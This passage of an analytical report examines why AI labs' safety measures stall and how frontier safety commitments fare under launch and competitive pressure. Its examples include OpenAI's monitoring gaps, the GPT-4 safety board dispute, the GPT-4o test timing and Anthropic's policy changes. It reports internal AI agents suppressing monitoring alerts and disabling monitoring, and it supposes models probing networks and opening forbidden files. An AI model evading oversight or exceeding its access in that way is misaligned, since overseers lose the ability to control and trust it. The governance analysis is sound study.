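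The company's calculation also leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose the same accident would do $10 billion of damage to people who could never recover the money from the company. Lowering the chance of the accident by one percentage point would then be worth $100 million to them, in addition to the $50 million it is worth to the company. If the measure costs $20 million, the company should buy it out of self-interest. If it costs $80 million, the company would lose $30 million by buying it, even though the total benefit would be $150 million.

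No change to the internal budget would solve that. The company would need another reason to take the harm into account, such as legal liability, regulation or executives willing to accept a loss to prevent it.

### How far the example holds

The example assumes that everyone knows the measure lowers the risk from 3% to 2%. In practice nobody can observe such a difference, especially for an accident that has never happened. If the real reduction were 0.3 percentage points, the company would gain only $15 million and would be right to refuse. Two honest, well-informed people could easily disagree by more than that. The product team may also know something the safety team does not, such as that another safeguard already covers most of the same risk. A refusal alone is therefore poor evidence of bad incentives.

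The $20 million may be wrong too, particularly if most of it is revenue from a delayed launch. Suppose the delay postpones $20 million of revenue by one month and every customer waits. At a discount rate of 10% a year, this costs the company about $170,000. But if the customers sign up with a rival, the company could lose the full $20 million and their later business. Leike points out that customers who connect their software to a model can switch providers easily. If the company replaces the product on a fixed date, the delay also cuts a month from the product's time on sale. A safety team that asks for a delay should find out which of these cases applies before it accepts the product team's figure.

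Some safety measures improve the product. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to models of similar size without its alignment training, and that testers on average preferred a much smaller InstructGPT to the original GPT-3. If the measure in the example also brought the product team $16 million in profit, the team would be $1 million better off and have a reason to agree to it.

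OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 may have attracted fewer users because of its safeguards. It launched with more cautious ones than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which became more widely used. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways.

Labs have good commercial reasons to adopt safety measures that customers like. The measures a safety team still wants adopted are therefore more likely to be ones that bring in no revenue, and the split-incentive example fits those best.

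### Costs without public figures

OpenAI said its security changes after the Hugging Face attack brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not give the total cost or the cost of the two-week training pause during which it expanded its monitoring. In November it said that its safety requirements slow model releases, but it did not estimate the delay or the lost revenue.

The public figures for monitoring and classifiers cover compute and refusals, but not the salaries of the people who built these systems, the hours researchers spend on safety cases and false alarms, or the experiments they never ran. Anthropic counts refusals but has not said how many customers it loses because of them. Neither company has published an estimate of how much its measures reduce the chance of a costly accident.

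The labs themselves may not have some of these figures. Compute is easy to measure, but few companies would record how long a researcher took to restart a job after a false alarm. An executive who hears that a monitor is too expensive may be relying on an estimate in which everything except the compute cost is a rough guess.

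## Why do measures stall when nobody opposes them?

Many measures stall without anyone making a decision about them. Everyone who hears about a monitor may think it is a good idea, yet a year later it covers the same runs as before. When an executive rejects a monitor as too expensive, the safety team can at least come back with better figures.

An unopposed measure may stall because it has no owner with the authority to push it through, or because it sits too low on a long list of priorities. The people who know about a danger may also not be in touch with those who could act on it. Managers may see no benefit from prevention, or grow used to warning signs that have so far led to no harm. An employee who keeps raising the matter may suffer personally for doing so. Most of the evidence comes from other industries and from interviews with technology workers, because labs rarely publish records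 of their internal decisions.

### No owner with authority

A measure can stall when it depends on several teams and each waits for another to act first. Suppose a safety researcher proposes a monitor on training runs. It needs compute from one budget, engineers from another team and changes to software that a third team maintains. All three managers agree to the proposal, but the compute manager wants to know when the engineers will start, the engineering manager wants to see the compute first, and the software team won't change its code for a tool that doesn't exist yet. The researcher can remind the managers but can't give them orders, and the executive who could has never heard of the problem.

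Published safety policies often don't require anyone to decide whether to take a costly measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Companies need some room for judgement, since they can't foresee every case, but a company with a policy worded this way can put off the decision indefinitely without breaching it.

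OpenAI and Anthropic name the people who decide on releases, but those people are not automatically responsible for a monitor on ordinary training runs. Labs' internal rules may be clearer than their published ones.

In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues found similar problems in a wider group of companies. They held semi-structured interviews with 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations on four continents. The interviewees described unclear accountability, badly informed trade-offs with performance, and incentives that worked against them. Their companies mostly acted in response to outside pressure. This makes sense if nobody owns the work, because a complaint from a regulator or a journalist forces the company to choose someone to answer it.

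The study is limited as evidence about AI labs because it covered companies that use AI as well as companies that develop it. The managers who disappointed these interviewees might also have described events differently.

A senior title solves the problem only if it comes with the power to assign people. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI and recommends dedicated high-level roles for safety staff and traceable responsibilities. A head of safety who can't move an engineer from one project to another is in much the same position as the researcher with three friendly managers.

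### Too many priorities

Raymond Arnold, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2023 that careful AI development is hard for organisational reasons even if the technical problems can be solved. He started from a plan he thought several labs broadly shared. A lab would use AI systems that people can still control to help align more capable ones, and before each increase in capability it would ask whether the next system was safe to run. Most of the debate was about whether this could work technically. Arnold assumed it could and asked what sort of company could carry it out.

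He concluded that the company would have to be able to stop, possibly indefinitely, and that most companies are bad at this. The signs that a pause is needed are subtle, and they are easiest to miss when noticing them would mean giving up a major plan. A manager who calls a pause then has many employees with nothing to do. Some will worry about losing their jobs and press for a restart. Others may carry on with capability research unsupervised, or take what they know to a less careful company.

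Arnold had the impression that people at labs ranked organisational readiness among their top seven priorities. He thought it had to be in the top three or it would not happen. He argued that a company can pursue only a few things seriously, and that changing its culture takes long and active attention from someone with the chief executive's clear backing.

His evidence for the number three was thin. It came mainly from a decade of trying to change how groups work, and he admitted that he might not persuade anyone with different experience. He also pointed to a group of five hospitals in Iowa that reported a large fall in serious safety events after eight years of effort, though he did not know exactly what they were counting.

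The reasoning behind the number is stronger. Suppose an engineering team has 100 working days available each month, and its first three projects need 95 of them. The monitor is seventh on the list. If the first three projects stay on schedule, it competes with three others for the remaining five days. If one of them overruns, the monitor gets no time, though the team's manager can still truthfully say it is on the plan.

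Interviews at technology companies support this. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. The interviewees struggled to get ethics prioritised in companies that organised their work around product launches. The study also found that what a company's policies required, what its teams did and what resulted could all differ.

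Some commenters thought Arnold's argument did not go far enough. One said that a company gets only one top priority, and that any priority placed above careful organisation would override it too often. But this commenter also thought that a company that put careful organisation first would probably never get started. Another described managers who avoided asking staff both to ship fast and to improve reliability, for fear that staff would use each goal as an excuse for missing the other. Arnold agreed that a company could give its employees only one top priority, but thought a small leadership team could keep several in mind.

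If he is right, where safety ranks among the executives' priorities matters less than whether it is somebody's first task. Another commenter described companies that work this way. Arnold had drawn on research into high-reliability organisations, such as nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers, which run dangerous operations with very few accidents. The commenter thought developers of computer chips and self-driving cars were a closer match for AI labs, because they build new things in stages and a missed fault can ruin them. These developers often split their engineers into a design team and a verification team. The verification team, which may be the larger, has the job of finding as many important faults as it can. Senior managers then review the evidence and decide whether to release the product, wait, or release a reduced version.

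A separate team of this kind does not have to persuade its own engineers that safety comes first. But if its work has to run inside other teams' software, as the monitor does, it still needs their help.

One commenter doubted that companies would do any of this voluntarily and predicted that, with some exceptions, companies with highly developed risk management would have it because of government regulations. Arnold expected staff to resist rules that made no sense to them, and did not think any regulation he could realistically imagine would make a lab careful enough. These views are compatible, because a law can give an executive a strong reason to want a monitor while the monitor's quality still depends on the people who build and run it.

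On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, and it gave no date for a restart. This is some evidence against Arnold's pessimism about stopping. But the announcement came shortly after the attack on Hugging Face, when safety was an unusually high priority for everyone, so it is weak evidence of whether a lab would do the same in a year without such an attack.

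### Information that stays in one team

In a large organisation, several teams may each know part of a danger, and each part can look tolerable on its own. Suppose a lab's evaluation staff notice a model probing the network around its test environment. The infrastructure team knows that a service on that network has an old vulnerability, and the security team knows that the service keeps poor logs. Each team records a minor problem to fix later, although anyone who knew all three facts would stop the tests immediately.

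After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI addressed weaknesses of this general type. It removed potentially vulnerable services that several workloads shared, cut back standing access rights and began to improve how it collects security logs. It has not said who knew about these weaknesses beforehand.

Risk estimates can go wrong in the same way. Kroll and colleagues note that organisations often multiply component failure rates and then ignore the tiny result. Suppose a lab has two safeguards that each fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail at once one time in 10,000. But if both rely on the same login service, which breaks one time in 200, they will fail together at least that often, which is 50 times the estimate. Only someone who knows how both safeguards work would spot the mistake.

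A group can also pass on evidence without explaining the conditions under which it holds. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a new subsystem in Boeing's 737 MAX-8 airliner. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues blame business pressure for much of this, so the case was not only a failure to pass on information. A lab could make a similar mistake in good faith if it cited a safety test of one model as evidence that a later model with access to more tools was safe.

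Reorganisations make these problems worse. Ali and colleagues' interviewees said they lost contacts and knowledge they depended on because their companies reshuffled teams so often. Security rules may have a similar effect at AI labs. When a lab restricts who can discuss its methods to keep them from being stolen, people who need each other's knowledge are less likely to share it.

OpenAI's new alarm avoids one of these delays by alerting the safety, security and research teams at the same time, so none of them has to decide whether the others should know. This works for events that a monitor can detect, but it doesn't help with a weakness recorded only in one team's task list.

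### Benefits nobody sees

A successful safety measure often leaves no visible evidence that it worked. If a lab runs a monitor for a year and has no serious incident, nobody can say whether the monitor prevented one, but its cost appears in the accounts every month.

The management researchers Nelson Repenning and John Sterman described the general problem in their 2001 article *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. They used case studies of companies to examine why useful improvement programmes so often faded away.

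In their account, a team's output depends on the hours it spends on production and on its capability, meaning how much it gets done per hour. Capability declines unless people spend time on maintenance, training and removing the causes of faults. When output falls short of a target, managers can tell people to work harder or give them time to improve the process. Managers under pressure tend to cut the time for improvement, because it takes hours away from production now and raises output only months later, while harder work brings results within the week.

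Some invented figures show how the feedback loop works. A team has 200 hours a week, spends 40 of them on upkeep, and produces one unit in each of the other 160. Its manager needs more output and cancels the upkeep. Output jumps to 200 units, and the manager looks good. But without upkeep, output per hour falls by 5% a month. After five months the team produces about 155 units a week, fewer than it did at the start, although everyone is working as hard as they can. The shortfall puts the manager under more pressure, making it even harder to spare 40 hours for upkeep. If the manager restores them anyway, output drops further, to about 124 units, before it can recover.

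Repenning and Sterman called this a capability trap. It is hard to escape because the manager sees the gain from the shortcut immediately and has probably stopped thinking about it by the time the damage appears. The manager may then be tempted to blame the staff for being lazy or careless and push them harder. People are also praised for rescuing a failing project but not for preventing a crisis, and ambitious employees notice which kind of work leads to promotion.

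Much of this account applies to safety work at an AI lab. Kroll and colleagues observe that organisations undervalue maintenance and leave it out of their models of risk. Ali and colleagues' interviewees found it hard to express ethics in numbers, but their companies rewarded staff for meeting numerical goals.

A lab differs from a factory in two ways that suggest the problem is worse at a lab. First, a factory that neglects its machines will eventually see more breakdowns, which its managers can learn from. A lab that leaves some training runs unmonitored may see no decline until a serious incident, and perhaps not even then if nobody detects it. Second, the improvements Repenning and Sterman describe raise the output of the team that makes them, whereas the team that bears the burden of a safety measure may see little of the benefit even if it works.

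A lab can make some of the benefit visible. It can count the attempted break-ins that a monitor caught, or plant test cases and report how many the monitor found. Executives still can't learn from these figures how many disasters the company avoided, but the engineers who maintain the monitor can cite them as results of their year's work.

### Getting used to near misses

Prevention loses support when nothing happens, and it can also lose support when something does happen but turns out harmless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the second pattern the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

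Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. From 1981, engineers found that hot gas had damaged the rings on some flights, and the design did not allow for such damage. They studied it, concluded that the seals had enough safety margin, and approved further flights. When damage appeared again, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement, and a problem that would once have grounded the shuttle became an ordinary item in the flight reviews.

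On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because the forecast was much colder than for any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board.

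Vaughan found that people had mostly followed procedures under which the damage had come to count as acceptable. She did not find a group of managers who knowingly broke the rules to meet a schedule. Kroll and colleagues summarise her work as showing that social, organisational, political and economic conditions had obscured the safety concerns. Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after staff had treated damage from loose foam as a maintenance problem with the heat-resistant tiles. NASA classed faults as familiar or unfamiliar, and familiar ones caused less alarm.

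Training doesn't necessarily prevent such habits. A commenter on Arnold's argument described a laboratory where his wife had worked with dangerous viruses. Staff had about a month of safety training and had to pass an exam before they could enter. Yet some put off changing a filter or battery when their protective suits signalled that it was due, and stayed up all night to finish experiments. The commenter's explanation was that people relaxed because nothing bad had happened before, which is plausible, though this is a single second-hand account.

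For example, a model at a lab might do something odd in a test, such as trying to open a file it has no permission to access. Staff investigate, find no harm and let the work continue. The next model does it more often, and staff close the report faster because they now know the behaviour. By the fifth model, they list it in a table of known issues, although nobody ever decided to allow it.

There are several reasons for caution about applying Challenger to AI labs.

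- Engineers could hold a damaged O-ring and measure it. Staff at a lab may disagree over whether a model's odd behaviour was a near miss, a quirk of the test or a harmless mistake.
- The shuttle kept broadly the same design from flight to flight, so past flights were at least some guide to the next. A new model may have abilities that the last one lacked, which makes a good record less reassuring. It also gives the lab a natural occasion to look again at what it has accepted.
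- NASA launched a few times a year and held a formal review each time. A lab may start many runs in a day, and most of them get no such review.
- A public inquiry opened NASA's records, and Vaughan could study them for years. No outsider has had comparable access to a lab, so there is little direct evidence of how often labs normalise warning signs.

Vaughan's case also comes from an organisation that failed. Kroll and colleagues argue that before many famous disasters, people knew about the risks and did not act on them. They may well be right, but plenty of organisations also tolerate known faults for decades without a disaster, so a study of accidents can't show how often tolerated faults lead to accidents.

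On the evening before the Challenger launch, the Thiokol engineers felt that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, and they didn't have the data. Labs can instead put the burden of proof on those who want to continue. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms does this by requiring staff to show conclusively that an alarm is false or pause the activity. The rule will become less effective if false alarms are common, because people who have cleared 50 of them will too easily conclude that the next one is false.

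### Personal risk

All of these obstacles are easier to overcome if somebody keeps pressing for the measure. That person may have to chase the three managers every week, argue for moving the monitor up the list and object when a familiar warning appears in the table of known issues. Each of these steps takes up colleagues' time or delays something they want.

Suppose the employee succeeds and a launch slips by two weeks. Colleagues know who caused the delay, but nobody can point to an accident it prevented. The employee will need those colleagues' help with the next measure, and they may also have a say in the employee's promotion. A sensible employee learns to object only in the most serious cases, so it looks to executives as if staff have few concerns.

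Ali and colleagues similarly concluded from their interviews that individuals who raised ethical problems took on great personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds, because the companies had no settled way to handle such problems. The study concerned AI ethics in product development. Staff who work on catastrophic risks at a well-funded lab may have more status and better job prospects, but they still depend on other teams' goodwill.

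Kroll and colleagues see several preconditions of disaster across the information technology sector, including a culture of "no bad news". They suggest that organisations accept and reward "curmudgeons", people who are critical almost to a fault. A company that follows this advice will have to tolerate many objections that turn out to be wrong.

Other industries protect objectors with stop-work authority, which lets any employee halt work that looks unsafe. When a commenter asked Arnold about it, Arnold liked the idea but thought labs were several steps away from it. It is easier to write a rule that protects the single act of stopping a job than one that protects someone who spends six months asking for a monitor.

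### The gap in OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI's August 2026 account is a rare public admission that a safety measure did not have full coverage. The company acknowledged that monitoring the workloads it considered riskiest had left out some training and inference in which models used tools.

The company then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol. After it determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools.

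This shows that a gap existed and that OpenAI could write a much broader rule within weeks. OpenAI already monitored its internal coding agents, so it knew how to do at least part of the work. But the new system needed new engineering and more compute, and the company paused some training while it expanded coverage, so it does not follow that OpenAI could have closed the gap at any time with little effort.

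The account does not explain why the gap lasted. OpenAI seems to have deliberately covered the riskiest workloads first. It called those workloads risky partly because they had access to tools, but some of the runs it left out also involved tools. Perhaps those runs used weaker models or had less access.

The published facts fit several explanations for the gap. A manager may have compared the cost of wider coverage with the risk and decided to wait. A safety team may have asked for more coverage, but other engineering work took priority. Or the original limits may have been sound for earlier models, and nobody was responsible for revisiting them as the models improved. OpenAI has not said who set the limits, whether anyone objected, or when the company last reviewed them, so neglect could explain the gap but has not been shown to.

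The problem may extend beyond one company. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that the research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning warned that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan and Manning have written with leading researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic and are well placed to hear about such cases, but it is unclear from their remark how many of these safeguards were ready and why the labs had not used them.

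### When delay is good judgement

Some measures deserve to stall. Arnold himself wrote that many security procedures are theatre, meaning they look protective without reducing danger, and that engineers who have suffered from excessive testing rules have reason to be suspicious. He had heard of a biology laboratory rule that staff must wash for a full 15 minutes after getting a substance on their hands. People who worked in such laboratories had a good idea of how safe their materials were, and saw the rule as an attempt to avoid blame. Once staff think this about one rule, they may stop taking the others seriously.

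Kroll and colleagues make a related complaint about AI. They call some auditing and documentation of models "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" because nobody has shown how these activities lead to safer results. They also argue that better models, benchmarks and guardrails cannot establish safety by themselves, since accidents can arise from the way people interact with components that work correctly. Many safety researchers would not go that far, and a lab that did could still want guardrails.

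A useful measure can also be badly designed. A monitor that raises hundreds of false alarms will exhaust the people who answer them, and a research manager who asks for a better version is helping the safety team. Waiting can also be right if a cheaper method is nearly ready or the engineers it needs are busy with a more serious danger. Outsiders can't tell a measure delayed for these reasons from one that everybody has forgotten.

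People inside the company can often tell whether a measure was delayed deliberately or neglected. If the delay was deliberate, somebody should be able to name who decided on it and roughly when. If the measure was neglected, people usually say it is "on the roadmap", and each team believes another is dealing with it.

A considered delay also has a reason that could stop being true. A manager who says "we will wait until the false alarm rate is below 1%" or "we will extend monitoring when a model reaches this level in cyber tests" has committed to acting when that condition is met. "Now is not a good time" sets no condition, so the delay can last for years. It is a bad sign if the reason changes whenever the safety team removes the previous objection, for example if a manager objects to the compute a measure requires, receives a version that needs less, and then objects to the staffing.

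It also helps to look at what the company does in the meantime. A lab that can't yet monitor a group of runs could cut their network access or use a weaker model for them. If it has done so, it has probably thought about the risk. If the safety team itself would rather have the engineers work on something else, the delay is probably sound.

These signs don't show whether the decision was correct, since a named manager with a clear reason may still misjudge the risk. A direct test is a better way to check whether a measure is theatre. The safety team can specify which failure the measure should catch, stage a harmless example without warning the people who run the measure, and see whether they notice. If they don't, the colleagues who resisted the measure had a point, at least about its current form. If they do, the team can take the result to the manager who controls the engineers.

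## Do written commitments hold when a launch or a rival presses?

A manager who agrees to extend a monitor once models reach a certain score in cyber tests has made a small commitment. A safety framework contains similar commitments for a whole lab. While the question is still hypothetical, executives decide what they will do, so that they don't have to argue about it in the week before a launch.

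OpenAI and Anthropic have since faced pressure on several of these commitments from launch dates and competitors. They kept some and rewrote others, and in a few cases people who were there disagree about what happened.

### How a commitment should work

Suppose a lab promises not to release any model that can break into a well-defended network unaided, unless a monitor covers every customer's use of it. The ability to break in is the threshold, which the lab sets in advance, and the monitor is the required safeguard. Evaluators test the model on practice networks to see whether it has crossed the threshold. A named executive then reviews the test results and the state of the monitor, and either signs the release or refuses.

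The threshold may be too loosely worded to settle anything. People could argue for weeks about which networks are "well-defended".

The test may be too short. Suppose the model breaks in on one attempt out of 100. Evaluators with time for 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of seeing it break in at least once, but with time for only 50, their chance is about 40%. After the shorter test, the executive will probably receive a truthful report that the model never broke in.

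A lab may narrow what a safeguard has to catch, or install one that doesn't work. For example, the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

A signature is a reliable check only if the person signing is well informed and independent. An executive may approve a release because a superior wants it, or because someone has told her, wrongly, that the reviewers are satisfied.

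A lab can also change the commitment itself, sometimes for good reasons. Labs wrote the early thresholds for models that did not exist yet, so some were bound to measure the wrong thing. But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat when a company neither lists nor explains its changes.

### The safety board and GPT-4

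The best-known dispute over sign-off concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, with processes dating from 2021. Microsoft said in 2023 that the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release, and that they had used the process for GPT-4.

In the winter of 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's board of directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* takes this account from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. According to Gizmodo's summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, the discrepancy came to light when a director asked for the documents.

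Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, before the safety board had approved it. According to Windows Central, an independent director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended. Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that nobody told its leadership when Microsoft went ahead. If so, Altman may have had nothing to disclose at that meeting, but *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* lists the test among the things he failed to tell the directors.

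In May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". Gizmodo describes memos by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in which the company's general counsel is "confused" about how Altman got that impression.

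The companies' explanations are thin. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". Even if true, this does not rule out a later test with GPT-4. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 there and confirmed it only after The New Yorker's investigation. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said in 2024 that Altman could always find an innocuous explanation for the directors' concerns, for example that someone had misinterpreted something. Toner is a critic of Altman, so her description is weaker evidence than his actual replies would be.

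Several of the witnesses also had reasons to be hostile. Toner lost her board seat when Altman returned after the directors dismissed him in 2023, and Murati and Musk now run other AI companies. A busy chief executive could also honestly misremember which of three features a committee had approved. Still, the accounts come from people in different positions, and Murati gave hers under oath.

None of this seems to have hurt anybody. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that the model in India did not pose a huge risk. She objected because she wanted the company to make a habit of following its process before models became more dangerous. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that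 of Musk's xAI.

The directors could dismiss Altman, the chief executive, but relied on him to tell them what the safety board had decided. Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, told the court that they lacked confidence in the information they received. An easy remedy would have been for the safety board to send its decisions straight to the directors, which would also have protected Altman if he had made an honest mistake.

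### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework replaced some informal practices with written tests for catastrophic risks. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big opportunity to use them. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The tests took one week, and the Post reported that the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

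A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. In April he had warned executives, including Murati, that time would be short, and they agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

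OpenAI says in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside testers also had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before its release. The complaint about a single week therefore concerns the new tests for catastrophic risks, which the staff who complained expected the model to pass.

The fallback was a good idea because a company with another product to show on launch day is under less pressure to ignore a bad result. But the plan would have worked best with a clear test result. An odd result that needed two more weeks of investigation would have left the executives to guess, and the Safety Advisory Group already knew it would have little time to study the results. The leaders had fixed the date first and fitted the tests into the remaining time. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, and the preparedness representative said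 the team itself had concluded that it should not do it that way again.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic faced a different problem in May 2025, when it could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. At the time, its Responsible Scaling Policy used numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. ASL-3 applied to models that could substantially help someone with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

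On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Its staff had ruled out the need for them in earlier models but could not do so for this one, so the company applied them before reaching a final answer. The safeguards included the constitutional classifiers and more than 100 security controls. One control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model weights, a measure RAND's experts had argued over heatedly a year earlier.

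This is probably the clearest case of a framework working as intended at a launch. The safeguards made the product slightly worse for some legitimate users, and not all competitors had done the same. Anthropic could have released the model under the old rules while it kept testing. Most of the safeguards already existed, which also helped. Sharma and colleagues had published the first classifiers months before, so the company did not have to risk missing its launch date to develop new safeguards.

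But on 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the security part of the standard. The revised version no longer required protection against what it called sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who had, or could get, access to systems that process the model weights. Anthropic described the change as minor and recorded it in the policy's list of changes.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that the change was minor, because a large share of the technical staff might have such access. He objected to a company lowering a standard just before having to meet it, though he did not claim that the change made a catastrophe much more likely.

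Greenblatt's objection is fair even if the new standard was the better one. Stopping a determined employee who works with the weights every day is very hard, and a lab might reasonably leave that for a higher level. Security staff may also learn what a standard demands only when they try to meet it, which happens shortly before the deadline. Outsiders couldn't tell whether this had happened or Anthropic had run out of time. The company could have helped them judge by stating which requirement it would otherwise have missed and for how long.

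### If a rival releases first

OpenAI's 2018 charter contained a clause committing the company to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building safe, human-level AI first. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, made this clause his main safety demand during the negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment. According to Tech Brew's summary of The New Yorker's investigation, he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a project.

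The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed and conclude that its adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and it promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

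The reasoning behind this is reasonable. If another company has already released a downloadable model that gives anyone detailed help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI blocks the same help in an equally capable model, attackers will use the other one. OpenAI would lose customers and prevent very little harm.

The argument is weaker when the second release adds to the danger, for example by reaching far more people, working more reliably, or being built into tools that the first model cannot use. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant for such cases, but OpenAI decides whether its own release meets the condition.

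Similar clauses at several companies could also lower standards step by step. Suppose three labs each block 95% of dangerous requests. One releases a model that blocks only 80%. The second lab then drops to 85%, which is still safer than the first, and the third drops to 83% because two competitors have already relaxed. Each lab can say that it added little to the existing risk. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that this can happen when companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Public acknowledgement offers some protection, because the second lab would at least have to explain itself before the third one followed.

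### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had made the strongest promise to stop regardless of what other labs did. From its first version in 2023, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause the training or release of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic may still delay a model it considers dangerous, but it no longer promises to do so when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

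Anthropic had several reasons. It had hoped that other labs would adopt similar rules and that governments would turn them into law, but this had only partly happened. Tests had not given the clear answers that the policy assumed, so months could pass in which nobody could show that a model was dangerous or that it was safe. Some safeguards for the highest levels might also be impossible for one company to build alone, as RAND had said of security against state attackers.

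Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful lab stops while others continue, the world may become less safe, because the least careful companies then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping Anthropic's model training would not help anyone.

The policy drops the old pledge and instead separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds the Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals that Anthropic grades itself on, and regular Risk Reports, in which the company explains the dangers of its models and its case for going ahead.

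A company has some reason to withdraw a promise before it has to break it, because staff, regulators and competitors can plan around a modest commitment that the company means to keep. If Anthropic's executives had privately concluded that they would never stop alone, the old pledge was misleading people.

A pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the lab. Anthropic dropped its pledge as its models neared the levels that might have triggered it. The new condition may rarely be met, since the leading labs often release similar models within weeks of each other. If every lab will stop only when it is well ahead, a close race will never produce a pause, however dangerous the models become. OpenAI's pause over Astra in 2026 shows that a lab can stop without an unconditional pledge, though that pause followed an accident.

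### A game between two labs

Economists use a simple game to show why such a promise is hard to keep. Two labs have each built a new model, and both know of a safety measure that would take three months to install. Each lab must choose whether to delay its launch to install the measure or launch without it, without knowing what the other will choose. The points in the table show how good each outcome is for a lab, counting everything it cares about.

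| | Lab B delays | Lab B launches |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A delays | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Lab A launches | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If Lab B delays, Lab A gets 3 by delaying and 4 by launching. If Lab B launches, Lab A gets 1 by delaying and 2 by launching. Launching is better by one point in both cases, so Lab A should launch whatever it expects Lab B to do. Game theorists call this a dominant choice. Lab B faces the same figures, so both launch and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had delayed.

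A regulator could impose a penalty of 1.5 points on any lab that launches without the measure. If Lab B delays, Lab A then gets 3 by delaying and 2.5 by launching. If Lab B launches, Lab A gets 1 by delaying and 0.5 by launching. Delaying is now the dominant choice. Any penalty above 1 has this effect, because launching was worth exactly one point more than delaying. With a penalty of exactly 1, the labs would be indifferent.

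A lab will also consider the chance that an unsafe launch goes undetected. If the regulator catches only one in four, the penalty has to exceed 4 points for the lab to expect to lose more than 1.

Anthropic's old pledge committed it to delay regardless of what the other lab did. If the other lab believed the pledge, it would launch and get 4 points, leaving Anthropic with 1, which is roughly what Anthropic complains about.

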